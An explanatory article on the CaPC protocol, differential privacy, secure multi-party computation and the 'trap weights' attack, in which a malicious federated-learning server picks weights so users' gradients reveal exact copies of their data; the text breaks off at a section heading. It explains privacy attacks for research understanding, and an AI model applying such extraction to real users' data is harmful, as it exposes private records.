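# CleverHans Lab on privacy in collaborative and federated learning

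## The lab, federated learning and the difference between confidentiality and privacy

CleverHans Lab is a Toronto research group that works on the security and privacy of machine learning. Nicolas Papernot, an associate professor at the University of Toronto, leads it there and at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute. The lab is still active in 2026, though its recent work is in a different area of the field. In June it showed that freely available AI models can drive a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads, according to the University of Toronto's September interview *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*. The lab's profile of Papernot, *Prof. Nicolas Papernot*, also lists him as co-director of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program.

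Between 2021 and 2023 the group and its outside co-authors published four papers on how several parties can learn from each other's data when none of them is allowed to hand it over.

- In February 2021 Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *CaPC Learning*, presented a protocol that lets a hospital ask other hospitals' models to label a case without showing them the case. They published it at ICLR 2021, a large machine learning conference.
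- In December 2021 Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, attacked federated learning, the most common way of training a model on data that stays with its owners. A server can pick model weights that make users' updates contain their data. The paper appeared at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in July 2023.
- In January 2023 the same six authors followed with *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023), which carries the attack over to a version with two extra layers of protection. It went to the same conference.
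- In October 2023 Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, proposed a protocol that has no central server at all.

Papernot and Adam Dziedzic co-wrote all four, so they were proposing alternatives to federated learning as well as criticizing it. Franziska Boenisch, Roei Schuster, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and Ilia Shumailov joined them on both attacks, while Christopher Choquette-Choo, Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Xiao Wang of Northwestern University worked on both protocols.

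### One round of federated learning

Federated learning trains one shared model on many users' data by having each user compute updates locally and send only those updates to a server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. A phone keyboard predicts the next word better if its model has learned from what people really type, but that includes passwords and private messages.

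A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step, and each adjustment follows a gradient: a list with one number per weight, giving the direction and rate at which the error on some data changes with that weight. Users normally average the gradient over a group of data points, a mini-batch. As Boenisch and colleagues describe the protocol, a round goes like this:

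1. The server picks a small sample of m users from the whole pool and sends each of them the current weights, W.
2. Each of these users draws a mini-batch from the data on their own device, runs it through the model, measures the error and computes the gradient.
3. Each user sends the gradient back. The mini-batch stays where it was.
4. The server averages the gradients and moves the weights a small step against the average.

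In symbols, with G₁ to Gₘ for the users' gradients and η for the step size:

G = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₘ) / m

W′ = W − ηG

If a weight is 0.50 and three users' gradients for it are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, the average gradient is 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.48. The server updates every weight this way at once, perhaps millions, and then starts the next round with a new sample of users.

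Real deployments usually reduce the number of messages. In federated averaging, the variant that McMahan and colleagues recommend, each device takes many small training steps on its own data before it reports back, and the server averages the resulting models, weighting each by how much data the user has. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. The server still chooses the starting weights, which users take part and when. A user only receives a model and computes an update, and has to trust the server for the rest.

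### "Data never leaves the device"

The argument for calling this private is that a company that never collects the messages cannot lose them, sell them or hand them over. McMahan and colleagues tied the design to data minimization, the principle of collecting only what the task needs, and pointed out that the server can discard each update after applying it. They also noted that an update can never contain more information about the user than the raw data, and will generally contain much less.

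That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because even an update containing all the information in the raw data would satisfy it. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that users must still place some trust in the server, and gave an example in a footnote of what an update can reveal. Suppose the model has one input per word in the dictionary, and a user computes a single gradient over everything they have typed. The gradient is zero for every word the user never typed, so the non-zero entries reveal the user's vocabulary. McMahan and colleagues expected sums of many gradients from denser models to be harder to attack, but said attacks were still possible.

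Google's public announcement, *Federated Learning*, had no such footnote. McMahan and Ramage (2017) wrote that the method gives smarter models and lower power consumption, "all while ensuring privacy", and that Google was testing it in its Android keyboard. They did describe secure aggregation, which was then on its way to production and shows the server only the combined update of all users in a round.

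Recent publications only partly support the claim. EDPS's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, still credits federated learning with reducing privacy risks because raw data stays at its source. That is true, but *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimization in machine learning, calls the same protection "leaky" because a curious server can extract whole training examples from a user's update. Federated learning remains well suited to medicine, where patients' records sit in many separate health systems, but even there *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists data-privacy risks among its drawbacks.

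Google's researchers have also changed their approach. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) acknowledges that current systems let outsiders verify little of what the server does, and proposes defining federated learning by privacy principles instead of by where the computation happens. The system in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) moves most of the work from the phone to trusted hardware on the server side. The four Toronto papers concern the older design, in which the device computes the update and the server collects it.

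### What a hospital can give away without showing a record

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "privacy" for two protections. In *Beyond federation*, a post on the lab's blog, Dziedzic, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) separate them using the example of two hospitals, one specializing in hearts and the other in lungs. The heart hospital would like a prediction from the lung hospital's model for a patient who struggles to breathe.

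Confidentiality means that no party can read another party's raw data, queries or model. Encryption can provide it here by preventing the lung hospital from seeing the patient's scan and the heart hospital from seeing the lung hospital's records or model weights.

Privacy means that a computation's output reveals little about any single record used in it. Encryption does not provide this, because the heart hospital has to be able to read the answer. Models tend to fit the examples they trained on more closely than new ones. Suppose the lung hospital's model gives its prediction 99 percent confidence for one scan but only 70 percent for similar ones. Anyone who has that scan and can query the model has good reason to think the patient was treated at the lung hospital, and may also be able to infer what for. Researchers call this membership inference. Dziedzic and colleagues cite a 2019 version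 that uses gradients. An attacker with full access to a model computes the gradient for a data point, and an unusually small gradient suggests that the model trained on that point.

Confidentiality and privacy can each exist without the other. For example, a hospital could send all its files to an outside statistician, who reads them and publishes one average with enough noise added that it reveals almost nothing about any patient. The published average would protect patients' privacy even though the hospital had not kept their files confidential from the statistician.

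Dziedzic and colleagues wrote that, by these definitions, plain federated learning offers confidentiality but not privacy. The claim of confidentiality now looks too strong, because it is hard to argue that a server cannot read a user's photograph if it can compute the photograph exactly from the gradient. Franzese and colleagues therefore treat such reconstruction as a breach of confidentiality, whereas the earlier papers treated it as a privacy problem.

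### Differential privacy

Confidentiality is close to yes-or-no, while privacy comes in degrees because any useful output depends on the data. The standard way to measure privacy is differential privacy, which uses a number called epsilon (ε) to limit how much one record can change the probability of any output.

Let d be the lung hospital's files and d′ the same files without one patient. Let M be a computation that involves some randomness, and S any set of results it might produce. In the definition that Choquette-Choo and colleagues use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

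Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The term δ is a small allowance for rare failures. With δ set to zero to simplify the arithmetic, adding or removing one patient can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε.

At ε = 2 that factor is about 7.4, so a result that had a 1 in 1,000 chance without the patient has at most a 7.4 in 1,000 chance with them. At ε = 20 the factor is about 485 million, so a result with a 1 in 400 million chance without the patient could be a certainty with them. An outsider who starts out thinking it 50–50 that the patient is in the files can be at most 88 percent sure after seeing the output at ε = 2, and at most 99.9999998 percent sure at ε = 20. These are worst cases. The real leak may be far smaller, but that isn't guaranteed. The CaPC experiments used ε = 2 on a dataset of photographed house numbers and ε = 20 on a dataset of small pictures of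 animals and vehicles.

Random noise makes the inequality hold. If the hospital wants to publish how many asthma patients it has, it adds a random number x to the count, drawn so that the probability of x falls off as e^(−ε|x|). Adding or removing one patient shifts this curve sideways by one, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, the limit the definition sets. The average size of the noise is 1/ε, which is half a patient at ε = 2 and ten patients at ε = 0.1. An error of ten patients hardly matters in a count of 4,000 but would ruin a count of 12, so strong privacy reduces relative accuracy much more for small groups than for large ones.

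The guarantee protects information about individuals but still lets people learn general facts from the data. Dziedzic and colleagues give the example of a doctor who learns from the data that large tumours point to cancer. The doctor should learn this whether or not a particular patient's file was included.

Losses also add up. If the hospital answers 100 questions at ε = 0.1 each, plain addition gives a total of 10. A sharper theorem that Choquette-Choo and colleagues quote lowers this to about 5.9 but adds one in 100,000 to δ. The total still grows with every answer, so it is treated as a privacy budget, and a party that has used up its budget has to stop answering.

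### Honest-but-curious and malicious parties

Any promise of confidentiality or privacy depends on an assumption about how the other parties behave. An honest-but-curious party, which cryptographers also call semi-honest, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. In federated learning, this would be a server that runs every round correctly but also keeps and studies a copy of each update, which no user could notice.

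A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way to get what it wants. A malicious server might send one user a doctored model. Users can be malicious too. Franzese and colleagues worry about participants who submit bad updates to spoil the shared model and participants who pool what they have seen.

CaPC assumes honest-but-curious parties, which may be reasonable for hospitals bound by contracts and regulators. Franzese and colleagues use the example of competing banks and assume that a bank will break the rules whenever that serves its interest. The honest-but-curious assumption is harder to justify for a phone maker and its customers, because the company that wrote the protocol also runs the server, and a few rogue employees might be enough to misuse it. In *All You Need Is Matplotlib*, a 2022 post on the lab's blog, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that users who want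 privacy from federated learning still have to trust whoever deploys it. A proof that covers only honest-but-curious servers gives users no assurance if the server deviates from the protocol.

### Computing on numbers that nobody may see

Both of the lab's protocols use secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without learning anything about each other's inputs except what the result reveals. One building block is secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal it only when combined.

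For example, hospitals A, B and C have 12, 30 and 25 patients with a rare disease and want to know the total without disclosing their own figures. They agree to add modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Each hospital picks two numbers at random and chooses a third so that all three add up to its figure. It keeps one of these numbers and sends one to each of the other hospitals.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
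|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 12 | 45 | 81 | 86 |
| B's figure, 30 | 7 | 58 | 65 |
| C's figure, 25 | 90 | 14 | 21 |
| Column total, last two digits | 42 | 53 | 72 |

B holds 81, one piece of A's figure. That piece alone fits any figure from 0 to 99 equally well, so B learns nothing from it. Each hospital then announces its column total. The totals add up to 42 + 53 + 72 = 167, and the last two digits, 67, are the correct answer. Addition is easy to do this way, but comparing two numbers or running a neural network on hidden inputs takes more demanding cryptography and many more messages.

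The hospitals learn only the total, but they can infer more from it. If A and B add their own figures together and subtract them from the total, they get C's 25. If the three hospitals repeat the exercise a day later, and the only change is one new patient at C, the total rises from 67 to 68. Anyone who knows that a neighbor went into hospital C that morning can then guess the diagnosis. The cryptography worked perfectly on both days, but hiding that patient would have required adding noise to the total.

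## CaPC: asking other institutions' models for a label without revealing the question

CaPC (Confidential and Private Collaborative learning) lets an institution get one label for a case from many other institutions' models. It builds on PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles), which Papernot developed with colleagues at Google in 2016. PATE limits what the label reveals about the training data, and CaPC adds cryptography that hides the case, the models and each model's vote.

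### A noisy vote among models that share no data

In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) start with one organization that holds a sensitive dataset. The organization splits the data into parts that don't overlap and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. To label a new image, each teacher votes for one class. The organization adds random noise to each class's vote count and releases only the class with the highest noisy count. A "student" model then learns from public images labeled this way, and the teachers stay secret.

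With n_j(x) for the number of teachers that vote for class j on input x, the released label is

argmax_j { n_j(x) + noise_j }

where argmax means "the class j with the largest value". Any one record sits in the data of only one teacher, so removing it changes at most one vote. One count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, and the noise has to hide no more than that. This is much easier than hiding one record's effect on a gradient, where it can alter every number in the list.

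Suppose 249 models vote and each count gets Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 40. The gap between two noisy counts then has a standard deviation of 40√2, or about 57. The noise overturns a lead of 140 votes over a rival about 0.67 percent of the time, and a lead of 20 about 36.2 percent of the time. If one patient's record switches one vote from the leader to the rival, the lead shrinks by two, and these chances rise to about 0.74 and 37.5 percent. Someone who sees only the winning label learns very little about that patient in either case, but learns more from the close vote.

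So agreement among the models is good for both privacy and accuracy. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) used this in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* by leaving questions unanswered when the teachers have no clear majority. They also replaced the 2016 paper's Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces extreme values less often.

Agreement among the teachers also lowers the calculated epsilon. In the 2016 experiments on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a worst-case calculation for 1,000 labels gives an epsilon of about 26. Accounting for how strongly the teachers agreed reduced it to 8.19, with a student that was 90.66 percent accurate. But an epsilon computed from private votes slightly reveals information about them, so the 2018 paper shows how to add noise to that number too before publishing it.

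### Homomorphic encryption and garbled circuits

The organization running PATE sees all the data and all the votes. In CaPC, each voter is a different institution with its own records and model, and the institution asking for a label has an input it is not allowed to show anyone else, such as a patient's scan. CaPC uses two cryptographic tools to hold a vote under these conditions.

Homomorphic encryption lets someone do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If the heart hospital encrypts the numbers 3 and 4, the lung hospital can compute 2 × 3 − 4 on the encrypted values and get an encrypted 2, without seeing the 3, the 4 or the 2. Most of a neural network's computation consists of weighted sums like this one. Between the sums, the network applies other functions, such as replacing every negative number with zero. That replacement requires comparing hidden numbers with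 zero, which practical encryption schemes can't do directly.

Garbled circuits, which go back to Andrew Yao in the 1980s, can handle comparisons. Two parties write the computation as a network of logic gates. One party, the garbler, picks two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. At each gate, the garbler encrypts each possible output so that only the matching pair of input keys opens it, then shuffles the encrypted entries. The other party, the evaluator, receives the keys for the garbler's inputs and gets the keys for its own through oblivious transfer, a procedure that delivers one of two items without the sender learning which. Exactly one entry opens at each gate, so the evaluator can work through the circuit while seeing only random-looking keys. At the end, the garbler reveals what the output keys stand for.

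### One question, step by step

Suppose the heart hospital asks three other hospitals whether a patient has asthma, pneumonia or an embolism. Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe the protocol as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. **Encrypted query.** The heart hospital encrypts the scan with its own key and sends it out. Each answering hospital runs its model on the encrypted scan, using garbled circuits with the heart hospital for the steps that need comparisons. The lung hospital ends up with encrypted scores for the three diagnoses, say (1, 5, 0), which it cannot read.
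2. **Blinded scores.** The lung hospital can't just return the scores, because they reveal more about its model and patients than a bare label does. It subtracts random numbers from them, here (−6, 3, −4), while they are still encrypted. The heart hospital decrypts the result and sees (7, 2, 4), in which the highest entry is the wrong one.
3. **Split vote.** The two hospitals feed the blinded scores and the random numbers into a garbled circuit. Inside it, the scores come back together and the highest becomes a vote, (0, 1, 0). Neither hospital sees this vote. The circuit splits it by secret sharing and gives (5, −2, 7) to the heart hospital and (−5, 3, −7) to the lung hospital.
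4. **Noise.** Each answering hospital passes its share to the privacy guardian, a semi-trusted third party, which adds up the shares and then adds noise. The heart hospital adds up the shares it holds.
5. **Final comparison.** The guardian and the heart hospital put their totals into a second garbled circuit. It tells the heart hospital which diagnosis has the highest noisy count, and tells the guardian nothing.

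| | Heart hospital's share | Guardian's share | Vote, which nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung hospital | (5, −2, 7) | (−5, 3, −7) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Second hospital | (−3, 8, 1) | (3, −7, −1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Third hospital | (4, −6, 2) | (−3, 6, −2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Total | (6, 0, 10) | (−5, 2, −10) | (1, 2, 0) |

If the guardian draws the noise (1, 1, −1), its total becomes (−4, 3, −11). Adding the heart hospital's (6, 0, 10) gives (2, 3, −1), and the answer is pneumonia. In practice, the shares come from a far larger range of numbers. Also, with only three voters, noise strong enough to protect anyone would outweigh the votes.

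The heart hospital can now add the scan and its label to its training data and retrain. Another hospital can ask for a label next time. The hospitals don't train a shared model, and their models can be of different kinds. The 2026 survey *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* therefore classes CaPC as collaborative labeling, not collaborative training.

The proof of confidentiality compares this protocol with an imaginary one in which a trustworthy outsider collects everybody's inputs and gives the asker the noisy label. Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe a simulator that is given only the corrupted parties' own inputs and the output they are entitled to, but produces messages those parties couldn't tell from real ones. For a corrupted answering hospital, for example, it sends an encryption of zeros in place of the scan. Because the simulator can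 produce these messages without the other parties' secrets, the real messages can't be revealing those secrets. The argument assumes that the parties are honest but curious and that the underlying encryption and two-party protocols are secure.

### How much depends on the guardian

The guardian alone sees only random-looking shares, but if it colludes with the asker, the hospitals' votes are no longer private. Adding the guardian's total before noise, (−5, 2, −10), to the asker's total, (6, 0, 10), gives the exact count, (1, 2, 0). The two also hold each hospital's shares separately, so they can recover individual votes. For example, adding (5, −2, 7) to (−5, 3, −7) gives (0, 1, 0), which shows that the lung hospital voted for pneumonia. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore assume that the guardian colludes with no one. The guardian must also add the noise honestly, and the protocol gives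 the answering hospitals no way to check that it did.

Collusion among the other parties does less damage. It leaves confidentiality intact, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues say epsilon gets worse in proportion to the number of corrupted parties, C. They add enough noise to hide a change of one vote, but C parties together can change C votes. If the factor is simply C, ten corrupted parties would raise epsilon from 2 to 20.

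The calculation also relies on each record influencing only one voter. PATE guarantees this by splitting a single dataset into non-overlapping parts, but hospitals that can't see each other's files can't easily check whether they have treated the same patient. Someone with similar records at four hospitals could affect four votes.

### What the voting gained

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested CaPC on SVHN and on CIFAR10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles. They divided the SVHN training images equally among 250 simulated parties and the CIFAR10 images among 50. Three parties in each experiment asked roughly 550 questions each, then retrained on their own images plus the newly labeled ones. Average accuracy rose by 1.92 percentage points on SVHN, at an epsilon of 2, and by 4.09 points on CIFAR10, at an epsilon of 20. When the SVHN parties used three different model architectures,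 the gain was 2.64 points.

As a mathematical guarantee, an epsilon of 20 rules out almost nothing. It is so high because there were few voters. With noise of standard deviation 40, a label chosen by all 49 parties would still lose to any given other label 19 percent of the time. The CIFAR10 experiment therefore used a standard deviation of 7, which hides much less. Each asker also had its own budget, so three SVHN askers who pooled their answers could reach an epsilon of 6 by simple addition.

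CaPC helped most when the parties had gaps in their data. The researchers removed 80 percent of the horses, ships and trucks from CIFAR10, and 90 percent of the ones and twos from SVHN. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each class, rose by up to 9.94 points on CIFAR10 and 5.67 on SVHN. Asking about the images that the asker's own model was least certain about worked best, but it added only 0.8 and 0.38 points over asking about random images.

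A further SVHN experiment varied the number of parties.

| Parties | Accuracy gain (percentage points) | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.62 | 3.50 |
| 200 | 1.45 | 3.32 |
| 250 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 300 | 3.07 | 2.40 |
| 400 | 3.87 | 1.91 |

More voters give a larger gain and better privacy, as expected from the method. But part of the gain arises because the total amount of data stayed the same. With 400 parties, each one started with fewer images and so had a worse model with more room to improve.

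Four hundred participants is still far fewer than the billions that federated learning with differential privacy needs, according to Choquette-Choo and colleagues. That figure seems imprecise, since Dziedzic and colleagues give both billions and millions in the same blog post, but either number is far larger than any network of hospitals.

### X-rays with more than one finding

A chest X-ray can show both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so a vote with a single winner doesn't suit it. *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning* (Dziedzic, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2022) extends PATE and CaPC to such cases with three ways of voting. The simplest holds a separate yes-or-no vote on every condition and adds up the privacy losses. The second limits the total weight of each voter's ballot, which allows a tighter privacy bound. The third treats every combination of conditions as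 one candidate. This is only worthwhile when conditions strongly tend to occur together, because 11 conditions make 2,048 candidates. Dziedzic and colleagues recommend the second method wherever a sensible ballot limit exists.

With 50 voters, strong privacy allows very few answers. On Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs that can each contain several kinds of object, an epsilon of 2 allowed six answers, an epsilon of 10 allowed 113, and an epsilon of 20 allowed 403. Dziedzic, Suriyakumar and colleagues defend going up to 20 partly by citing earlier work that found models at that level robust to privacy attacks. That is useful evidence about the attacks people have tried so far, but differential privacy is supposed to protect against untried attacks too.

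They then ran CaPC at an epsilon of 20 and compared balanced accuracy before and after. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of a single model trained on all the data.

| Dataset | Voters | Before CaPC | After CaPC | One model with all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (photographs) | 50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 50 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MIMIC (chest X-rays) | 50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
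| PadChest (chest X-rays) | 10 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

On PadChest some other measures got worse, including plain accuracy, which fell from 0.90 to 0.88. These are the most realistic tests of CaPC, and the results are disappointing. A hospital does a little better than it would alone, mostly on conditions it has rarely seen, but it still misses most of the benefit of pooling the data.

### The price of encryption

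CaPC was still a "proof of concept" in October 2021, according to *Vector researchers help institutions ensure privacy and confidentiality when sharing ML models* (Gormely, 2021). The Vector Institute was about to show it to industry, health and government partners at a three-day bootcamp, and Dziedzic said the team was working on making it usable in the real world.

Speed was one obstacle. Choquette-Choo and colleagues timed the protocol on a small network called CryptoNet-ReLU. One encrypted prediction took about 14 seconds at the lowest encryption setting and 29 seconds at the next one up. Encryption made predictions 100 to 1,000 times slower than unencrypted predictions on an ordinary processor. Everything else in the protocol, including the blinding, the vote splitting and the noise, took 0.15 seconds.

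At 14 seconds each, 550 questions take an answering hospital a little over two hours, which is tolerable. The asker's load is heavier because it takes part in the computations with every answering party. With 249 of them, running the computations one after another would take more than three weeks.

Encrypted prediction has since become much faster. The usual test is now to run ResNet-20, a 20-layer network for CIFAR10 pictures, entirely under homomorphic encryption, so the asker only has to encrypt the picture and decrypt the result. *Pacifo* (2026) traces the early progress from half an hour per picture to about six minutes. Times on ordinary processors have stayed roughly at that level. *FHEON* (2025), for example, reports 403 seconds and 20.4 gigabytes of memory. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) lowers the average to 8.86 seconds per picture by processing 512 pictures together.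 For a single picture, *NPUFHE* (2026) cuts the time from 811 seconds on a conventional processor to 9.87 seconds on an AI accelerator chip, with accuracy only 0.2 points lower than that of unencrypted prediction.

CaPC could benefit from *NPUFHE* fairly directly, since CaPC's first step works with most methods of encrypted prediction. *NPUFHE* encrypts the picture but not the model's weights, which is fine for a hospital running its own model on its own machine. At 9.87 seconds per question, 550 questions would take about 90 minutes on a real image classifier, and the asker would have little to do. *NPUFHE* should also fix a leak that Choquette-Choo and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the software they used lets the asker find out parts of the model's design, such as which non-linear functions it contains.

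### Too few voters and repeated questions

Even with faster encryption, CaPC needs many voters. Choquette-Choo and colleagues want it to work with fewer than 50 parties, and propose that a small group create virtual ones. If each of five hospitals split its records into ten parts and trained a model on each, together they could cast 50 votes. One record would still affect only one vote, but each model would learn from a tenth of its hospital's data, so this only makes sense for hospitals with plenty of data.

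Papernot's group found a different weakness in noisy voting. In *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022) sent PATE the same query repeatedly. PATE adds new noise each time, so the answers vary, and their frequencies reveal the hidden vote counts. For example, if there are two labels, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 40, and the less popular label wins 36 percent of the time, then the other label must be ahead by about 20 votes. The attack extends this to ten classes by searching for the vote counts that best fit the frequencies. On images of house numbers, it got only about 5 percent of the votes wrong on average while staying within a normal privacy budget. More noise often made the attack work better, because without noise the same label would win every time.

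This doesn't break differential privacy, since the vote count reveals little about any single training record, but the count can still be sensitive. In a test with models that predict income, disagreement among the voters helped identify people with PhDs, even though the models had no data on education. A CaPC asker already has the patient's file, so the bigger worry is probably what the votes reveal about the other hospitals' data. Wang and colleagues point out that storing each answer and repeating it when the same question comes back, the natural defense, can't work when the questions are confidential, because the answering hospitals can't tell whether they have seen a scan before.

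### CaPriDe: removing the guardian

In *CaPriDe Learning* (CVPR 2023), Tastan and Nandakumar criticize CaPC for relying entirely on a semi-trusted guardian for privacy, losing accuracy to noise, and needing several rounds of communication for every question. In their alternative, each participant publishes its training data once, in encrypted form. The others run their models on it and compute, still under encryption, how far their predictions differ from the owner's. They return only the sum of these differences over a batch. The owner decrypts the sum and adjusts its model to reduce it.

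This works with as few as two participants. On CIFAR10, with the data split evenly, accuracy rose by 1.58 points for two participants and 5.52 for ten. Plain federated learning gained more, 3.46 and 15.44 points, but with much weaker protection. Tastan and Nandakumar did not test CaPC alongside these methods. Their method is also slow. They estimate that a participant with 1,024 small images needs about an hour of encrypted computation per round, so the 75 rounds in their experiments would take around three days, and the work grows with each added participant.

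Tastan and Nandakumar remove the guardian partly by giving up the guarantee it provided. CaPriDe has no epsilon unless the participants add noise. Its privacy otherwise depends on the argument that nobody can recover individual predictions from a batch total. That is plausible for a single total, but two totals can expose one person, as in the example of the three hospitals that added up their rare-disease patients. Tastan and Nandakumar suggest using a random subset of the samples in each round, partly to make such comparisons harder. The Toronto group's later protocol also needs no trusted third party, but it trains a shared model instead of exchanging labels.

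## Trap weights: how a malicious server reads users' data from their gradients

Unlike the hospitals in CaPC, users in federated learning send gradients to a server. Boenisch and colleagues found that these gradients often contain exact copies of some of the users' data, and that a malicious server can extract more copies by changing the weights it sends them.

### Dividing one gradient by another

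The leak occurs in a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives all of the input values. Suppose this is the model's first layer and the input x is a list of pixel values. Neuron i multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more number, its bias:

z_i = w_i · x + b_i

The neuron then applies the ReLU function, which outputs z_i if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron fires when z_i is positive.

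Let c_i be the rate at which the error L changes with z_i. A small increase in the bias raises z_i by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is c_i. A small increase in one weight raises z_i in proportion to the pixel that the weight multiplies, so the gradient for that weight is c_i times the pixel. For the whole row of weights:

∂L/∂b_i = c_i

∂L/∂w_i = c_i x

x = (∂L/∂w_i) / (∂L/∂b_i)

The user sends the server both gradients, so the server can recover the input exactly by dividing one by the other. This works for any neuron that fires, as long as c_i isn't zero.

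Researchers already knew that a server could recover a data point from gradients computed on that point alone. Users normally average gradients over a mini-batch, but Boenisch and colleagues noticed that ReLU often keeps this averaging from mixing the points together. If a neuron doesn't fire for a data point, that point adds nothing to the neuron's weight or bias gradients. So if a neuron fires for only one point in a mini-batch of 100, both gradients are that point's values divided by 100. The 100 cancels when the server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient, and the server recovers the point exactly.

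For example, take a mini-batch of three points with two values each, and two neurons whose biases are zero.

| Data point | z with weights (−1, 1) | z with weights (−1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | −0.60 | −0.69 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.10 | −0.08 |

The first neuron fires for the last two points. If they contribute 0.1 and 0.2 to its bias gradient, that gradient is 0.3. The weight gradient is 0.1 × (0.2, 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.5, 0.6) = (0.12, 0.20), and dividing it by 0.3 gives about (0.40, 0.67), a blend that matches neither point. The second neuron fires only for (0.2, 0.8). If that point contributes 0.1 to the bias gradient, the weight gradient is (0.02, 0.08), and dividing it by 0.1 gives exactly (0.2, 0.8).

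### Making neurons fire less often

The two neurons in the example differ only in their positive weight, which is 1 in the first and 0.7 in the second. Trap weights shrink the positive weights in the same way across a whole layer. Boenisch and colleagues fill each neuron's row with random numbers, half of them negative and half positive, and multiply the positive ones by a factor s below 1. Developers usually scale input values to between 0 and 1, so the inputs are never negative, and most data points produce a negative z with these weights. Each row has a different random pattern, so different neurons tend to fire for different data points.

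If the factor s is too small, no neuron fires and the gradients are all zero. If it is too close to 1, most neurons fire for several points and the server gets blends of those points. At a good setting on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 51.4 percent of the neurons that fired at all fired for just one photograph, compared with 4.4 percent for ordinary random weights.

The next table shows the share of data points the server recovered with zero error from mini-batches of 100, using a layer of 1,000 neurons. In the passive attack, an honest-but-curious server sends out ordinary random weights and does the division on the gradients it receives.

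| Dataset | Passive attack | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | about 6% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR10 (small pictures) | 26% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 22% | 45.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25% | 65.4% |

For the film reviews, the server recovers the lists of numbers that represent the words, then looks up the words. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for ImageNet, "more than 50%" of a mini-batch of 100. Reaching that figure takes 3,000 neurons, which gave a share of 57.9 percent. More neurons give each point more chances to be the only one that makes some neuron fire.

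The server also recovers a larger share of the data when mini-batches are smaller. With 1,000 neurons, it recovered 91.5 percent of the images in CIFAR10 mini-batches of 20, but 25.6 percent in mini-batches of 200. It recovered every film review from mini-batches of 20.

These figures include only perfect copies. On ImageNet, nearly as many neurons activated for two photographs as for one, and the resulting overlay can still reveal a lot about both photographs.

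The passive leak also persists as the model learns. Over 30 passes through the training data, the share of users' data a passive server could extract rose from 5 to 17 percent on MNIST and from 23 to 27 percent on CIFAR10.

A real user's photos may all show similar things, and older attacks tend to return an average of similar images. Boenisch and colleagues tested trap weights in this situation by giving each user CIFAR10 pictures from a single class, such as dogs. The attack recovered between 35 and 56 percent of the pictures, depending on the class.

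### Faster than guessing, and less visible than a new layer

Most earlier reconstruction attacks start from a random image, compute the gradient it would produce, and keep adjusting the image until its gradient resembles the user's. Boenisch and colleagues tested one such attack, developed by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, on a seven-layer network. With 32 restarts on a high-end graphics processor, it took an average of an hour and three minutes to reconstruct one CIFAR10 image approximately, while the division takes milliseconds.

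The closest competing attack, by Liam Fowl and colleagues, also reads data from a fully connected layer, but the server inserts that layer itself if the model has none near the input. Every neuron in the layer measures the same property, such as the image's average brightness, and fires above a different threshold. If exactly one image's value falls between two neighboring thresholds, the server can isolate that image by subtracting one neuron's gradients from the next one's.

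The inserted module uses neurons more efficiently than trap weights. To match their results on mini-batches of 100, it needed a size of roughly 150 on ImageNet, 200 on CIFAR10 and 400 on MNIST, compared with 1,000 neurons for trap weights. But the module changes the model's architecture, which trap weights do not, and its rows of identical weights are easy to spot.

### What the server needs

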